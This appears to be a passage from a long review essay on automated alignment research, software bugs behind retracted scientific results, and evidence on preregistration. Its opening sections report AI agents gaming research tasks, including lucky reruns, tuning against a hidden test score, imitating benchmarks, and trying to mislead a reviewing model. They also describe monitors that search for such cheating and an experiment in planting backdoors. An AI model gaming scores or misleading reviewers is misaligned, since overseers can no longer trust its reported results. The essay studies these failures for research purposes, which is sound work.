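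The audit also raises doubts about whether the benchmark gains on deception carry over to conversations. The winning method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but in three-turn audits it only lowered the deception rating from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way to the safest possible rating. For prompt injection, the two figures are much closer, at 79% and about 86%. The measures use different scales, and the audit grades the worst moment in a conversation, so I wouldn't expect an exact match. Still, a method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did as well in the audit as the winner, and one from the bottom got a worse audit rating than the untrained model despite improving on the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, and they leave open whether gains near the top of a leaderboard carry over to the audit.

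### Noisy scores and a score with no room to rise

A monitoring model searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating, and the researchers confirmed 39 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewing model. Some cases fit more than one category. Only one cheating entry, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The true number may be higher because the monitor relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning.

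Lucky reruns were a much bigger problem at Arcadia Impact. In its experiments, four to six Claude agents typically work on a task for about 16 hours and submit a couple of hundred entries. A hidden test scores each entry, and a leaderboard ranks them. To find out what an agent is doing, the team copies its conversation partway through and asks the copy about its goal and whether it would behave differently without the competition. A judge model then rates how well the agent's stated goal and its behaviour match what the researcher wanted. An agent could lie, and the question about competition may prompt a particular answer, but the team could compare the answers with the entries.

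The agent that submitted near-identical entries was working on the first task, teaching a model bundles of invented associations without damaging its other behaviour. When the team questioned it, it said that the ranking counted each agent's best result and that it would have stopped much sooner without the competition. Another agent had decided that the public score was uninformative and was tuning its method directly against the hidden score.

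In the run about Claude's influence on the AI safety community, the team noticed the resubmissions and tried to stop them. It asked the agents for new ideas, changed the scoring weights, and gave them a draft that the human researcher had been writing. Each time, the agents went back to resubmitting. A second, longer run with a different Claude model and no interventions had the same result. One agent in that run restarted with a fresh context and began to collect real data from a forum, but it went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place on the leaderboard.

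The second run had the same fixed conclusion as the first, so it can't test the team's suspicion that fixing the conclusion encouraged gaming. The 26 reruns that Chen and colleagues found suggest that a noisy score and a ranking that counts the best attempt are enough to encourage it.

In the most successful run, the agents had to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) that would survive later training. Their entries reached the maximum score almost immediately, so the score stopped being useful. The agents then built their own harder tests, improved their methods against those, and found a way to make the backdoor last. A repeat with one fewer agent went much the same way.

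The team thinks the agents pursued the task's purpose because they had no score left to raise. The task itself may also explain the result. An agent can test a backdoor by training the model further and checking whether the backdoor remains, but it has no comparable test for whether a blog post is right. Three tasks are too few to separate these explanations, so it would be premature to remove scores from every experiment.

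Wen and colleagues foresaw none of their agents' hacks, but the repeat runs are encouraging for anyone writing failure checks. If agents tend to fail in the same ways each time, a pilot run can supply much of the list of failures to check for in the real experiment. Chen and colleagues used earlier experience in this way when they instructed their monitor to look for agents that picked the best of many seeds.

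### Why errors may be harder to catch in alignment

Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in automated alignment research will be harder to catch than errors in research by humans. They are mainly concerned with what they call an overall safety assessment, in which a developer uses a whole body of experiments to estimate how likely it is that the next model is not scheming. The two Anthropic studies support some premises of their argument better than others.

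The argument starts from the fact that alignment researchers have to measure proxies, as both studies show. The weak-to-strong experiment used a small model in place of humans and a larger one in place of a future AI, and a method that did well in that setup made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues had much better proxies, several of which gave consistent results. But they say that benchmarks and audits only approximate how a model behaves in use, and the deception results show that two reasonable proxies can differ considerably.

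Somebody must then judge what the proxies show, and Bowkis and colleagues think that human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. They give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who believed without good evidence that a medium called the aether carried light. The flaw matters more with AI agents because developers train them on human approval. This training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so most of the remaining mistakes are ones that reviewers miss.

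Chen and colleagues reply that their problem avoids this danger. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the revised version, they refer instead to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". The new wording is more accurate, because people had to choose the benchmarks and decide how much capability loss to tolerate. Wen and colleagues had also misjudged how easily agents could exploit their data.

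However, the hacks were not especially hard to recognize once somebody looked. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. The studies therefore give good evidence that researchers misjudge their own measures, but little evidence that agents' errors are already too subtle for human reviewers. An error that everyone missed would not be in the papers. The Arcadia Impact team found that its agents' descriptions of their own work became harder to understand as a run went on, which would make subtle errors easier to miss.

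Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents' errors to be correlated, because agents share training data and often the same underlying model. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a new model is safe. If all ten rely on one mistaken assumption, they provide much less reassurance than ten independent results would.

The August study meets the conditions for this problem. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used one family of techniques. In a test on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents a different human idea, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. The reviewers also lacked variety. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the cases of cheating, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and graded the audits. Nobody measured whether these models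 made the same mistakes, so the premise is plausible but untested. A registered check that relies on another copy of the same model may have the same weakness.

The last premise is that alignment lacks safe feedback. In most sciences, later work exposes mistaken results, and the harm done in the meantime is usually tolerable. In alignment, however, if a safety assessment is too optimistic, a developer may release a misaligned model before anyone discovers the error.

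Neither Anthropic study tests this premise, because both had plenty of safe feedback. They used mostly small models and studied failures that researchers already knew how to measure. When the weak-to-strong method failed to help Claude Sonnet 4, the only consequence was some wasted effort. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions accordingly, noting that agents have nothing to optimize if a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that some failures may only appear when a model works for days. They also did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

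They came closest to the situation that worries Bowkis and colleagues in a trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, spent about 60 hours creating training data for it and closed 65% of the safety gap. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released version of Opus 4.8. But in this trial the agent was optimizing the Petri score, so the audit was no longer a separate test of the result.

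## Software errors that changed published results

Human scientists have published false results because of mistakes as simple as the ones AI agents make. The corrections and retractions record in unusual detail what went wrong. Many of these errors went uncorrected for years, although a check requiring fairly little effort would have exposed them.

| Published result | Fault | Time before correction | Cheapest check |
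|---|---|---|---|
| Genomic tests for cancer drugs | Reversed labels, duplicate samples, gene lists shifted by a row | About 4 years | Count distinct samples; compare label totals with the source |
| Slow growth under high public debt | Spreadsheet average omitted five countries | 3 years | Count the countries in each average |
| Hospital programme for lung disease | Swapped group codes | Under 1 year | Tabulate old codes against new ones |
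| Predicted signals of molecules | File order varied between operating systems | 6 years | Rerun on another operating system |
| Structures of transport proteins | Flipped sign in a conversion program | 5 years | Run the program on a protein of known structure |
| Active regions in brain scans | False statistical assumptions, plus a bug in one package | 15 years for the bug | Analyse scans that contain no effect |
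| Forecasts of civil war | Test data leaked into training | Up to 6 years | Repeat with the test data fully separate |
| Reasoning gains from reinforcement learning | Understated score for the untrained model | Weeks or months | Reproduce the developer's published score |
| Edits that wreck a language model | Code departed from the published formula | About 2 years | Rebuild the method from the formula |

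### Counting rows and labels

In late 2006, cancer researchers at Duke University announced a way to predict which drugs would help a patient. They took laboratory cell lines that were sensitive or resistant to a drug, picked the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and looked for the same pattern in patients. Doctors at MD Anderson Cancer Center wanted to use the method and asked two statisticians there to examine it.

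Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, traced a Duke team's published results to a series of elementary mistakes. For doxorubicin, the team had tested its predictions on 23 sensitive and 99 resistant patients, but the data it cited came from 94 sensitive and 28 resistant patients. Both add up to 122, which suggested that somebody had swapped the labels. The cell line labels were also reversed. The "sensitive" group included a line called NCI/ADR-RES, short for "adriamycin resistant", and Adriamycin is a brand name for doxorubicin.

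Only 84 of the 122 patient samples were distinct. One appeared four times, labeled sensitive once and resistant three times. The Duke team insisted that its labels were accurate, then issued a correction for the duplicates. Its replacement list of 95 samples still had 15 duplicates, six of them with contradictory labels.

Several gene lists were also off by one row. For the drug cisplatin, Baggerly and Coombes recovered 41 of the 45 listed genes by shifting the list back. The Duke team had cited the other four as biological evidence for the test, but the chip used in the experiment didn't measure two of them. In a later study of combined treatments, the best published predictions scored 0.943 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Baggerly and Coombes's closest reconstruction scored 0.348.

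By then the tests were guiding treatment. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), three trials enrolled a total of 127 patients. The breast cancer trial stopped in October 2009, restarted four months later and ended in November 2010. The original paper was retracted in January 2011.

The Office of Research Integrity's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) concluded that Anil Potti, who led the work, had falsified data, for instance by reversing the recorded response of 24 out of 133 patients in a submitted manuscript. Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings. It is therefore hard to say which of the published errors were bugs. Comparing the label totals with the source would have revealed a problem whether the errors were accidental or deliberate.

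A count would also have caught the best-known spreadsheet error in economics. In 2010, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies with public debt above 90% of GDP shrank by 0.1% a year on average. Politicians used the paper to argue for austerity. LSE's *Public debt, GDP growth and austerity* names the American congressman Paul Ryan and the British chancellor George Osborne among those who cited it.

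Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, repeatedly failed to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's growth figure, and his professor assumed that he must be wrong (World Economic Forum, *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion*, 2013). In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff gave him their spreadsheets, and he saw that one formula averaged only fifteen of the twenty countries. Herndon, Ash and Pollin put the correct growth rate at 2.2% in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013).

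On its own, the Excel error accounted for about 0.3 points of the 2.3-point error in the published growth figure of −0.1%, though the World Economic Forum's guide blames it for that figure. The rest came from missing data and a decision to weight countries equally, regardless of how many years of high debt each had. The New Statesman's *Reinhart and Rogoff* rightly called the spreadsheet error the most painful of the three faults and the least important. Checking the number of countries included would have caught the spreadsheet error but left most of the 2.3-point error in place.

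Checking counts can also miss swapped group labels. In 2018 the medical journal JAMA published a trial reporting that a programme to help people with chronic lung disease manage their condition after a hospital stay reduced return visits, when it had increased them. An analyst had reversed the group labels while converting the codes from 1 and 2 to 0 and 1. The *Notice of Retraction due to a programming error* (2019) gives corrected figures of 1.40 hospital admissions and emergency visits per patient in the programme and 0.72 in usual care, and the apparent benefit to quality of life also disappeared.

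The analyst had tested the code with programs that did not show the group names. If two groups are about the same size, their totals look right after a swap. A four-cell table of old codes against new ones would have shown the reversal, as would looking up one patient whose group the researchers already knew. The researchers found the error themselves and published a corrected version, which NEJM Journal Watch summarized as showing harm. Similar errors still get published. Retraction Watch's *Paper claiming vaping tops nicotine gum for smoking cessation retracted from JAMA* (2024) reports another trial that a JAMA journal retracted after two months, when the researchers told the editors about "significant coding errors".

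### Running the code on a different machine

Chemists identify molecules partly by their signals in nuclear magnetic resonance, or NMR. They can predict the signal of a proposed molecule and compare it with the measured one. A flexible molecule takes several shapes, so chemists average the predicted signals over them, giving more weight to shapes with lower energy. Patrick Willoughby and Thomas Hoye published scripts for this calculation, and many other chemists adopted them.

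The scripts read each shape's energy from one file and its signal from another, and matched the two by their position in lists. They got the lists from Python's glob module, which leaves the order of the files to the operating system. On a system that did not sort the files, the scripts could combine one shape's energy with another's signal, as Chemistry World explains.

In 2019, a University of Hawaii team studying compounds from a cyanobacterium found that a set of Python scripts gave different results on different operating systems. Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts* gives the team's results for one calculation. Windows 10 and an older version of macOS returned the correct value, 173.2 parts per million, while a newer macOS returned 172.7 and Ubuntu Linux returned 172.4. Both errors were under one part per million, but a different mismatch could produce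 a larger one.

The header of *nmr-data_compilation.py* (Willoughby, Luo and Sun, 2019) dates the script to August 2013 and its repair to August 2019. Willoughby said the scripts had worked properly six years earlier because the operating system did the sorting. The scripts could therefore have passed a test in 2013 without that result being much use to a chemist in 2019.

Chemistry World estimated that more than 150 papers might be affected. These papers are hard to identify because chemists seldom say which operating system they used (Bender, 2019). The repaired scripts sort the files and warn the user about possible problems.

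A rerun can catch this sort of fault only if the second machine differs from the first. An AI agent that repeats its experiment in an identical copy of its software environment will get the same wrong number. Even two different systems could agree on a wrong number if they happen to share a bad ordering. Shuffling the input files and running the analysis again would be an easier and more direct test, because the order of the files should not change the answer.

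### Testing on a known answer

Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published five papers, three of them in *Science*, on the structures of two proteins that carry substances across bacterial membranes. The group later retracted all five. By then, other papers had cited them 729 times, according to Gawrylewski in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*.

The cause was a program written in Chang's laboratory. Crystallographers work out a protein's shape from the way its crystals scatter X-rays. The sign of a small difference between paired measurements helps them distinguish the protein from its mirror image. The program flipped that sign when it converted the data.

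*Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (Jeffrey, 2009) explains why the sign error still produced a readable map of the protein. To interpret the measurements, a crystallographer must first locate a few heavy atoms in the crystal. The software offers two mirror-image arrangements of these atoms, and the researcher normally keeps whichever gives a readable map. With the sign flipped, the wrong arrangement gives the readable map, which shows the protein's mirror image.

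Jeffrey showed this by deliberately flipping the sign in data from two other proteins. The usual quality statistics barely changed. In the sharper data set, at 1.8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), a crystallographer could still see from the map that something was wrong. At 4.5 ångströms, the resolution of Chang's first structure, it was very hard to tell which way the protein's spirals turned.

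Chang's structure had other warning signs. Its free R factor, which measures how badly a finished model fits measurements held back from the fitting, was high. His group attributed this to disorder in the crystal and fitted sixteen copies of the model at once. This lowered the figure by seven points, but the structure was still wrong. Jeffrey thinks the group concentrated more on getting a publishable free R factor than on how well the model fitted the experimental map. Lowering the free R factor this way is fairly similar to an agent raising its benchmark score.

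Outside scientists doubted the result from the start. Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins, told Gawrylewski that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher provided the proof in 2006 by publishing a much clearer structure of a related protein. The best check beforehand would have been to run the conversion program on good data from a protein of known structure and see whether the structure came out reversed. Chang told Gawrylewski that he "didn't question" the program then, but now checks it all the time.

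His work on a second protein did not guard against the error, because its data went through the same program. An agent that confirms a result on three models with one faulty script has the same problem.

### Analysing data with nothing to find

A functional MRI scan measures activity at many thousands of points in the brain. Researchers often look for clusters of neighbouring active points, and software calculates how large a cluster must be for chance to be an unlikely explanation. At the usual setting, 5% of studies comparing people with no real difference between them should report a false cluster.

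Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested how often fMRI software finds differences between groups that should not differ. They repeatedly drew two groups at random from public scans of healthy people at rest and used the three most popular software packages to test for a difference. An earlier version of the paper, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), describes 1,000 such analyses for each combination of settings, or about two million in total. With a lenient threshold for what belongs to a cluster, up to 60% of the analyses produced at least one false positive.

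Most of the excess false positives came from the packages' assumption that the similarity between neighbouring points fades with distance along a particular curve. In real brains it extends further, so large clusters arise by chance more often than the software calculated. The tests also revealed a 15-year-old bug in 3dClustSim, a program in one of the packages, which set the minimum cluster size too low. Fixing it raised the minimum by 15% at one common setting. The other two packages did not have this bug but still produced far too many false positives.

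A laboratory can run this check without suspecting a particular fault, and it doesn't need two million analyses. If a package works, twenty comparisons where no real effect exists should give about one false positive. If the package's true false-positive rate is 60%, they should give about twelve.

Scott Slotnick objected that a resting brain is still active, so the scans were not empty. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017), in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*, replied that they had also randomly split scans of similar people doing a task into two groups and found the same false-positive rates. This answers the objection convincingly for comparisons between groups, because a random split creates no real difference whatever the brains are doing. It is a less direct answer for studies of a single group, where any activity common to everyone might look like an effect.

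The team then had to correct a claim of its own. The published paper implied that the problem affected some 40,000 studies, which was roughly the entire literature on functional MRI. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols wrote that he regretted the number and worked out a better one. He estimated that 80% of the papers contained original data, 59% of those corrected for the number of places they had searched, 79% of those used clusters, and 24% of those used the lenient threshold:

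40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

He rounded this to about 3,500 papers. Not all of them are wrong, since a strong effect would survive a better test. Another 13,000 papers had apparently made no correction for multiple testing, which is usually worse. The journal at first declined to print the correction because it concerned interpretation rather than fact, but later agreed. The headline number was the size of the whole field, not the product of a bug, and a few minutes of multiplication reduced it by a factor of eleven.

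### Leakage and weak baselines in machine learning

Data leakage is a common fault in machine learning. Information from the test data reaches the model during training, so the model's score overstates how well it will do on new cases. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023) collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 fields.

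Leakage takes several forms. The same record may appear in both the training data and the test data. A model's inputs may include information that would not be available in real use, such as a prescription for a drug that doctors give only after diagnosing the disease the model is supposed to predict. The test may also be unrepresentative, for instance if a forecasting model is trained on later years and tested on earlier ones.

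Kapoor and Narayanan examined several papers reporting that complex models easily beat logistic regression, a much older method, at forecasting civil war. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which leaked information about the answers into the test records. Once Kapoor and Narayanan removed such leaks, the complex models were not meaningfully better than logistic regression.

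Chang's free R factor had a leak as well. His crystals contained several near-identical copies of the protein, and his group chose the held-back measurements at random. Jeffrey points out that this left related measurements on both sides of the split and made the fit look better than it was. A search for duplicates finds the most obvious leaks, but not this one. A better check is to split the data again by whatever the records share, such as the patient or source document, and see whether the score drops. In Kasirzadeh's tests, AI agents made the same kind of mistake.

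A new method can also look good because researchers measured the old one badly. Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Ameya Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, which trains a language model by rewarding good answers. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), they compared the papers' scores for the untrained models with scores from the models' developers and from standardized tests. The papers' scores were often much lower. In several cases, the trained model scored worse than the untrained one did when properly evaluated.

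Suppose a model can solve 70% of the mathematics problems in a test, but a poorly chosen prompt or an overly strict answer format lowers its measured score to 50%. Training teaches it the format, and the score rises to 68%. The paper reports an 18-point gain, although the model is no better at mathematics. This is almost the reverse of the honesty example, because here the scorer penalizes unreadable answers.

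The remedy is to reproduce a published score for the untrained model before training begins. If the developer reports 70% and the experiment measures 50%, someone has to explain the difference first. The same check would have stopped Trehan and Chopra's world-model project, which had a broken baseline.

### Bugs in alignment and interpretability research

Detailed public accounts of bugs in alignment research are scarce. One of the best comes from OpenAI's 2019 work on training GPT-2, an early language model, from human preferences. The training rewarded text that people liked and penalized text that strayed too far from normal language. A code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing fluent text while being trained toward the lowest possible ratings. Because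 the researchers had told their human raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, the model soon produced only that kind of text.

The team was asleep during the run and noticed the problem once training had finished. Like Chang's program, the code contained two reversals that together produced a well-formed result, in this case fluent text. Scoring one text that people had liked and one they had disliked would have revealed the flipped reward before training. This bug didn't change a published result because its effect was obvious. A reversed reward for a subtler quality, such as whether a model admits uncertainty, might be much easier to overlook.

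Another bug changed published conclusions about Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside AI models. ROME changes a single fact in a language model by adjusting a small part of its weights. Other researchers later found that certain edits wrecked the whole model, and they treated this as a limitation of the method. Akshat Gupta, Sidharth Baskaran and Gopala Anumanchipalli showed in *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) that the collapses came from the code, which used two different versions of the same quantity in one formula. After they made the code consistent, they could make long series of edits without the model collapsing.

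Here the bug made a method look worse than it was and misled people who were studying the method's failures. Fei and colleagues often found the same mismatch between code and described method in AI agents' work. Independently reimplementing the method from the published formula takes more work than counting rows, but it is the most reliable way to find this kind of mismatch.

### Which errors were foreseeable

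Reversed labels and shifted rows were easy to foresee. Baggerly and Coombes had seen both before the Duke case. In one public data set, deleting a single spreadsheet cell had misaligned about a third of the gene descriptions. They wrote that "the most simple errors are common". After the Duke case, their group began requiring that most reports could be rerun from the raw data, recording software versions, and checking for data that had become separated from its labels. They also warned against using 0 and 1 in place of names, which the analyst on the JAMA trial did about a decade later.

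Specialists may foresee an error that ordinary users do not. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, a reply to the brain-imaging work, agrees that cluster tests fail at a lenient threshold and calls the problem well known. Yet one of the three packages used the lenient threshold by default, and about 65% of the studies using that package kept it. The reply maintains that the tests are valid at a strict threshold. Nichols is less sure, because his team's false-positive rates were almost always somewhat above 5% even at that threshold. An agent that has read the statistical literature might do better than the average user here, provided someone makes it record the warning as a check.

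It would have been much harder to predict the bug in 3dClustSim, the inconsistent formula in ROME or the effect of a future version of macOS on a chemistry script. But a researcher could have caught all three without predicting them. "The software finds differences where there are none" is a failure broad enough to cover both a wrong assumption and an unknown bug, but it has an exact test and threshold. "The answer depends on the machine" is another broad failure. A list of registered checks should therefore include a few failures like these as well as the specific ones that researchers have thought of.

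### The errors nobody found

Finding the known bugs often took luck, so others may remain undiscovered. Herndon needed the original spreadsheets, the Hawaii team happened to use several operating systems, and Higgins could not prove anything about Chang's structure until another group produced a better one. Baggerly and Coombes cite a survey of 18 papers in *Nature Genetics*, which required authors to deposit their raw data. The surveyors could not have reproduced the results of ten of the papers, even in principle, so outsiders have little chance of finding any bugs in those ten.

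Most of the known cases also involved striking claims or popular software, which attract people who want to build on them. A bug that produces an unremarkable result, or hides a real effect, gets much less attention. Researchers are probably also more willing to look for a mistake when a result disappoints them than when it confirms what they hoped. The documented cases are a good source of checks to register, but we can't use them to estimate how often research code is wrong, or to judge whether the simple errors found so far are typical of those still undetected.

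## What preregistration binds and what it has been shown to do

A list of checks drawn from past mistakes is not much use if the researcher can quietly change it after seeing the results. Preregistration makes such changes visible. Medical researchers have used it on a large scale since about 2000, and psychologists and economists adopted it later, so there is now a fair amount of research on whether it works. Nearly all of that research is about human scientists, and the findings are mixed.

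### What each kind of commitment binds

A preregistration is a dated record that nobody can alter, so researchers can't credibly claim to have planned something it does not contain. They can still depart from the plan, for good or bad reasons.

Psychologists normally expect a registration to include an analysis plan. Economists often register without one, as Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) explain in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* The American Economic Association's registry for randomized trials requires only basic information. About half of the researchers who register there also attach a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the hypotheses they will test and how, but nobody vets these plans. Economists can therefore truthfully describe a study as registered even if they left almost every choice about the analysis open.

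A registered report commits the journal as well as the researcher. Once reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researcher carries out the study properly. This removes much of the incentive to find a positive result.

| Commitment | What it fixes before the results | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registration alone | The study's existence, broad design and main outcome | Most choices about the analysis |
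| Pre-analysis plan | Hypotheses, measures, exclusions and statistical tests | Whether the plan is any good, and whether a journal will publish a failure |
| Registered report | A reviewed plan and the journal's promise to publish | How to handle problems that nobody foresaw |

Registered reports have been slow to reach AI research. When Odd Erik Gundersen surveyed the twenty leading AI journals some years ago, none offered the format. He pointed out that AI researchers mostly publish at conferences with a single deadline, which leaves no time for a review before the experiment. The problem is worse for an agent that finishes an experiment within an hour, because it would spend nearly all its time waiting for reviewers.

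### Why the order matters

Whether a researcher makes a prediction before or after seeing the data matters, even though the data are the same, because the order affects the test's severity, which is how likely the test was to expose a claim as false if the claim is false. The usual illustration is a man who shoots at a barn door and then chalks a target around the hole. The result is no evidence of his aim, because a terrible marksman could have produced the same display.

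Suppose a researcher wants to know whether fish oil protects people against air pollution. The researcher plans a two-sided test, which can detect either protection or harm and gives a false alarm 5% of the time if fish oil does nothing. The p-value is 0.08, meaning that a result at least this extreme would occur 8% of the time if there were no effect. That misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The researcher then switches to a one-sided test, which checks only for protection and halves the p-value to 0.04, and reports a discovery.

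If fish oil does nothing, a researcher who always switches to a one-sided test in the direction of the data will get a false alarm 10% of the time, and a reader of the paper can't tell that the rate has risen from 5%. Had the researcher registered the one-sided test at the start, the rate would have stayed at 5%.

The honesty experiment leaves even more room for this. If lies fall, or if they stay level while honest answers rise, the agent can report that the model has become more truthful. If only unreadable answers rise, it can say that the model has learned caution. An agent that chooses its interpretation after seeing the counts can almost always report success. The registered check removed that choice, which made it possible for the claim to fail.

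A registered test isn't necessarily a severe one, as shown by the agent whose disproof condition could never be met. A departure from the plan can also improve a study. If some measurements are obviously faulty and the plan didn't cover that, leaving them out may give a more accurate answer, though it also gives the researcher another chance to get a positive result. Readers need to know about the change to weigh the possible gain in accuracy against that extra chance.

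### Do registered studies report fewer successes?

If preregistration stops researchers from choosing an analysis to suit the data, registered studies should report fewer positive results. Several comparisons have found this, but none randomly assigned researchers to register or not, so each result has other possible explanations.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication.

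Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the later trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the investigators had been able to choose their main outcome at the end of the trial, many could have chosen that measure, and the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000. This finding is better evidence for registration than the drop in the success rate, because it shows how registration could have changed the published results.

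The drop is harder to interpret because the later trials were all registered and the earlier ones were not, so anything else that changed between the two periods could also have contributed. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. The earlier trials also more often measured things like blood pressure, weight or the width of arteries, which are easier to change than the number of deaths. That difference can't explain the drop, which also appears among trials whose main outcome was death or a clinical event such as a heart attack. In a rough sorting of Kaplan and Irvin's list, 7 of the 14 earlier trials of this kind found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

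Eighteen of the 25 later trials on their list had started before the registry opened in 2000, so the investigators can only have registered them partway through, a problem the paper doesn't discuss. Registering late could still have stopped investigators from switching outcomes at the end, but it is a weaker commitment than a plan made before any data exist. Brodeur and colleagues also mention an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys, which found no change in how often p-values fell near the significance cut-offs after medical journals began to require registration.

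*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The data supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Psychologists are unlikely to guess right 96% of the time, so the ordinary literature must be missing many failures. But the comparison can't separate the effect of preregistering a plan from the effect of the journal's promise to publish whatever the result. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, since that promise is most valuable when failure is likely.

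*Preregistration in practice* (Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 unregistered studies on related topics from the same year. The share of positive results was almost identical, at 69% and 68%, and effect sizes did not differ significantly. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and more of them included an advance calculation of how many participants were needed (55% against 23%).

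The preregistered and unregistered studies were measured differently, which weakens the evidence that preregistration alone does little to stop researchers from fishing for results. For the preregistered studies, van den Akker and colleagues counted the hypotheses in the plan. For the unregistered ones, they counted nearly every test in the results section, because they expected it to be too hard to identify which hypotheses mattered most. Many of those tests may have been minor ones that researchers had no reason to manipulate. Their figure of 68% for unregistered studies is also far below the 96% that Scheel and colleagues found, which suggests that the counting rule can affect the answer more than registration does.

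Brodeur and colleagues looked for p-hacking, which means trying or selecting analyses until a result becomes significant, in 15,992 test results from 314 papers on randomized trials in leading economics journals. P-hacking tends to leave too many results just past the significance threshold and too few just short of it, so they could look for it without identifying hypotheses. Of the 83 papers that had registered before the trial ended, 44 had a pre-analysis plan and 39 did not.

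Registration alone made no detectable difference to signs of p-hacking around the 5% threshold, but papers with a plan showed fewer signs, as did registered papers that discussed their sample size. Economists who write detailed plans may be more careful to begin with, though, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that the pattern might not last if journals made plans compulsory. Some people would then write a plan only to satisfy the rule. The warning applies directly to AI agents whose harness requires registered checks.

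If psychic powers do not exist, every positive result in parapsychology is false, so the field serves as a negative control for scientific methods. Wiseman and Watt (2026) note in *Study preregistration* that parapsychologists used an early form of registered report long before mainstream psychologists did, and that these reports contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles. Sceptics may have been more willing to register, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of registration either.

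The difference is largest for registered reports, smaller for detailed plans, and hard to find for registration alone. The commitment itself could explain this pattern, but careful researchers probably also prefer the stricter formats, and nobody has separated the two explanations.

### How often researchers keep to their plans

Ordinary preregistration may show little effect partly because researchers often depart from their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined every article that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Eleven of the articles' 38 plans could not be checked, four because it was unclear which document was final and seven because they left out basic details, most often the statistical analysis.

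Of the 27 studies that remained, two followed the plan exactly and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that was not fully disclosed. Some deviations were trivial, as when one team tested 81 children instead of 80 and said so. But 12 studies had undisclosed changes to the rules for excluding data and 13 had undisclosed changes to the analysis, and such changes can turn a failure into a success. The scoring was also lenient, because a plan vague enough to fit what the researchers did counted as followed, so researchers could score well by specifying very little.

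Medical trials did no better. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They accepted any openly declared change. Even so, 58 of the trials (87%) had discrepancies that called for a correction. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they included 365 undeclared new outcomes.

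The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. The registered plans allowed outsiders to find the discrepancies, but the editors, who had the power to correct the record, mostly chose not to.

In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* that seemed to show how well rigorous methods work. Neuroscience News reported at the time that researchers from four universities had discovered and replicated 16 new findings using practices that included preregistration. The journal retracted the paper in 2024. According to the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the paper said the researchers had preregistered the analyses behind the claim in its title, but they had not. The notice also cites "selection of outcome measures and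 analyses with knowledge of the data".

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), she writes that the paper also claimed preregistration for its pilot studies, but that she could find only a handful of those records.

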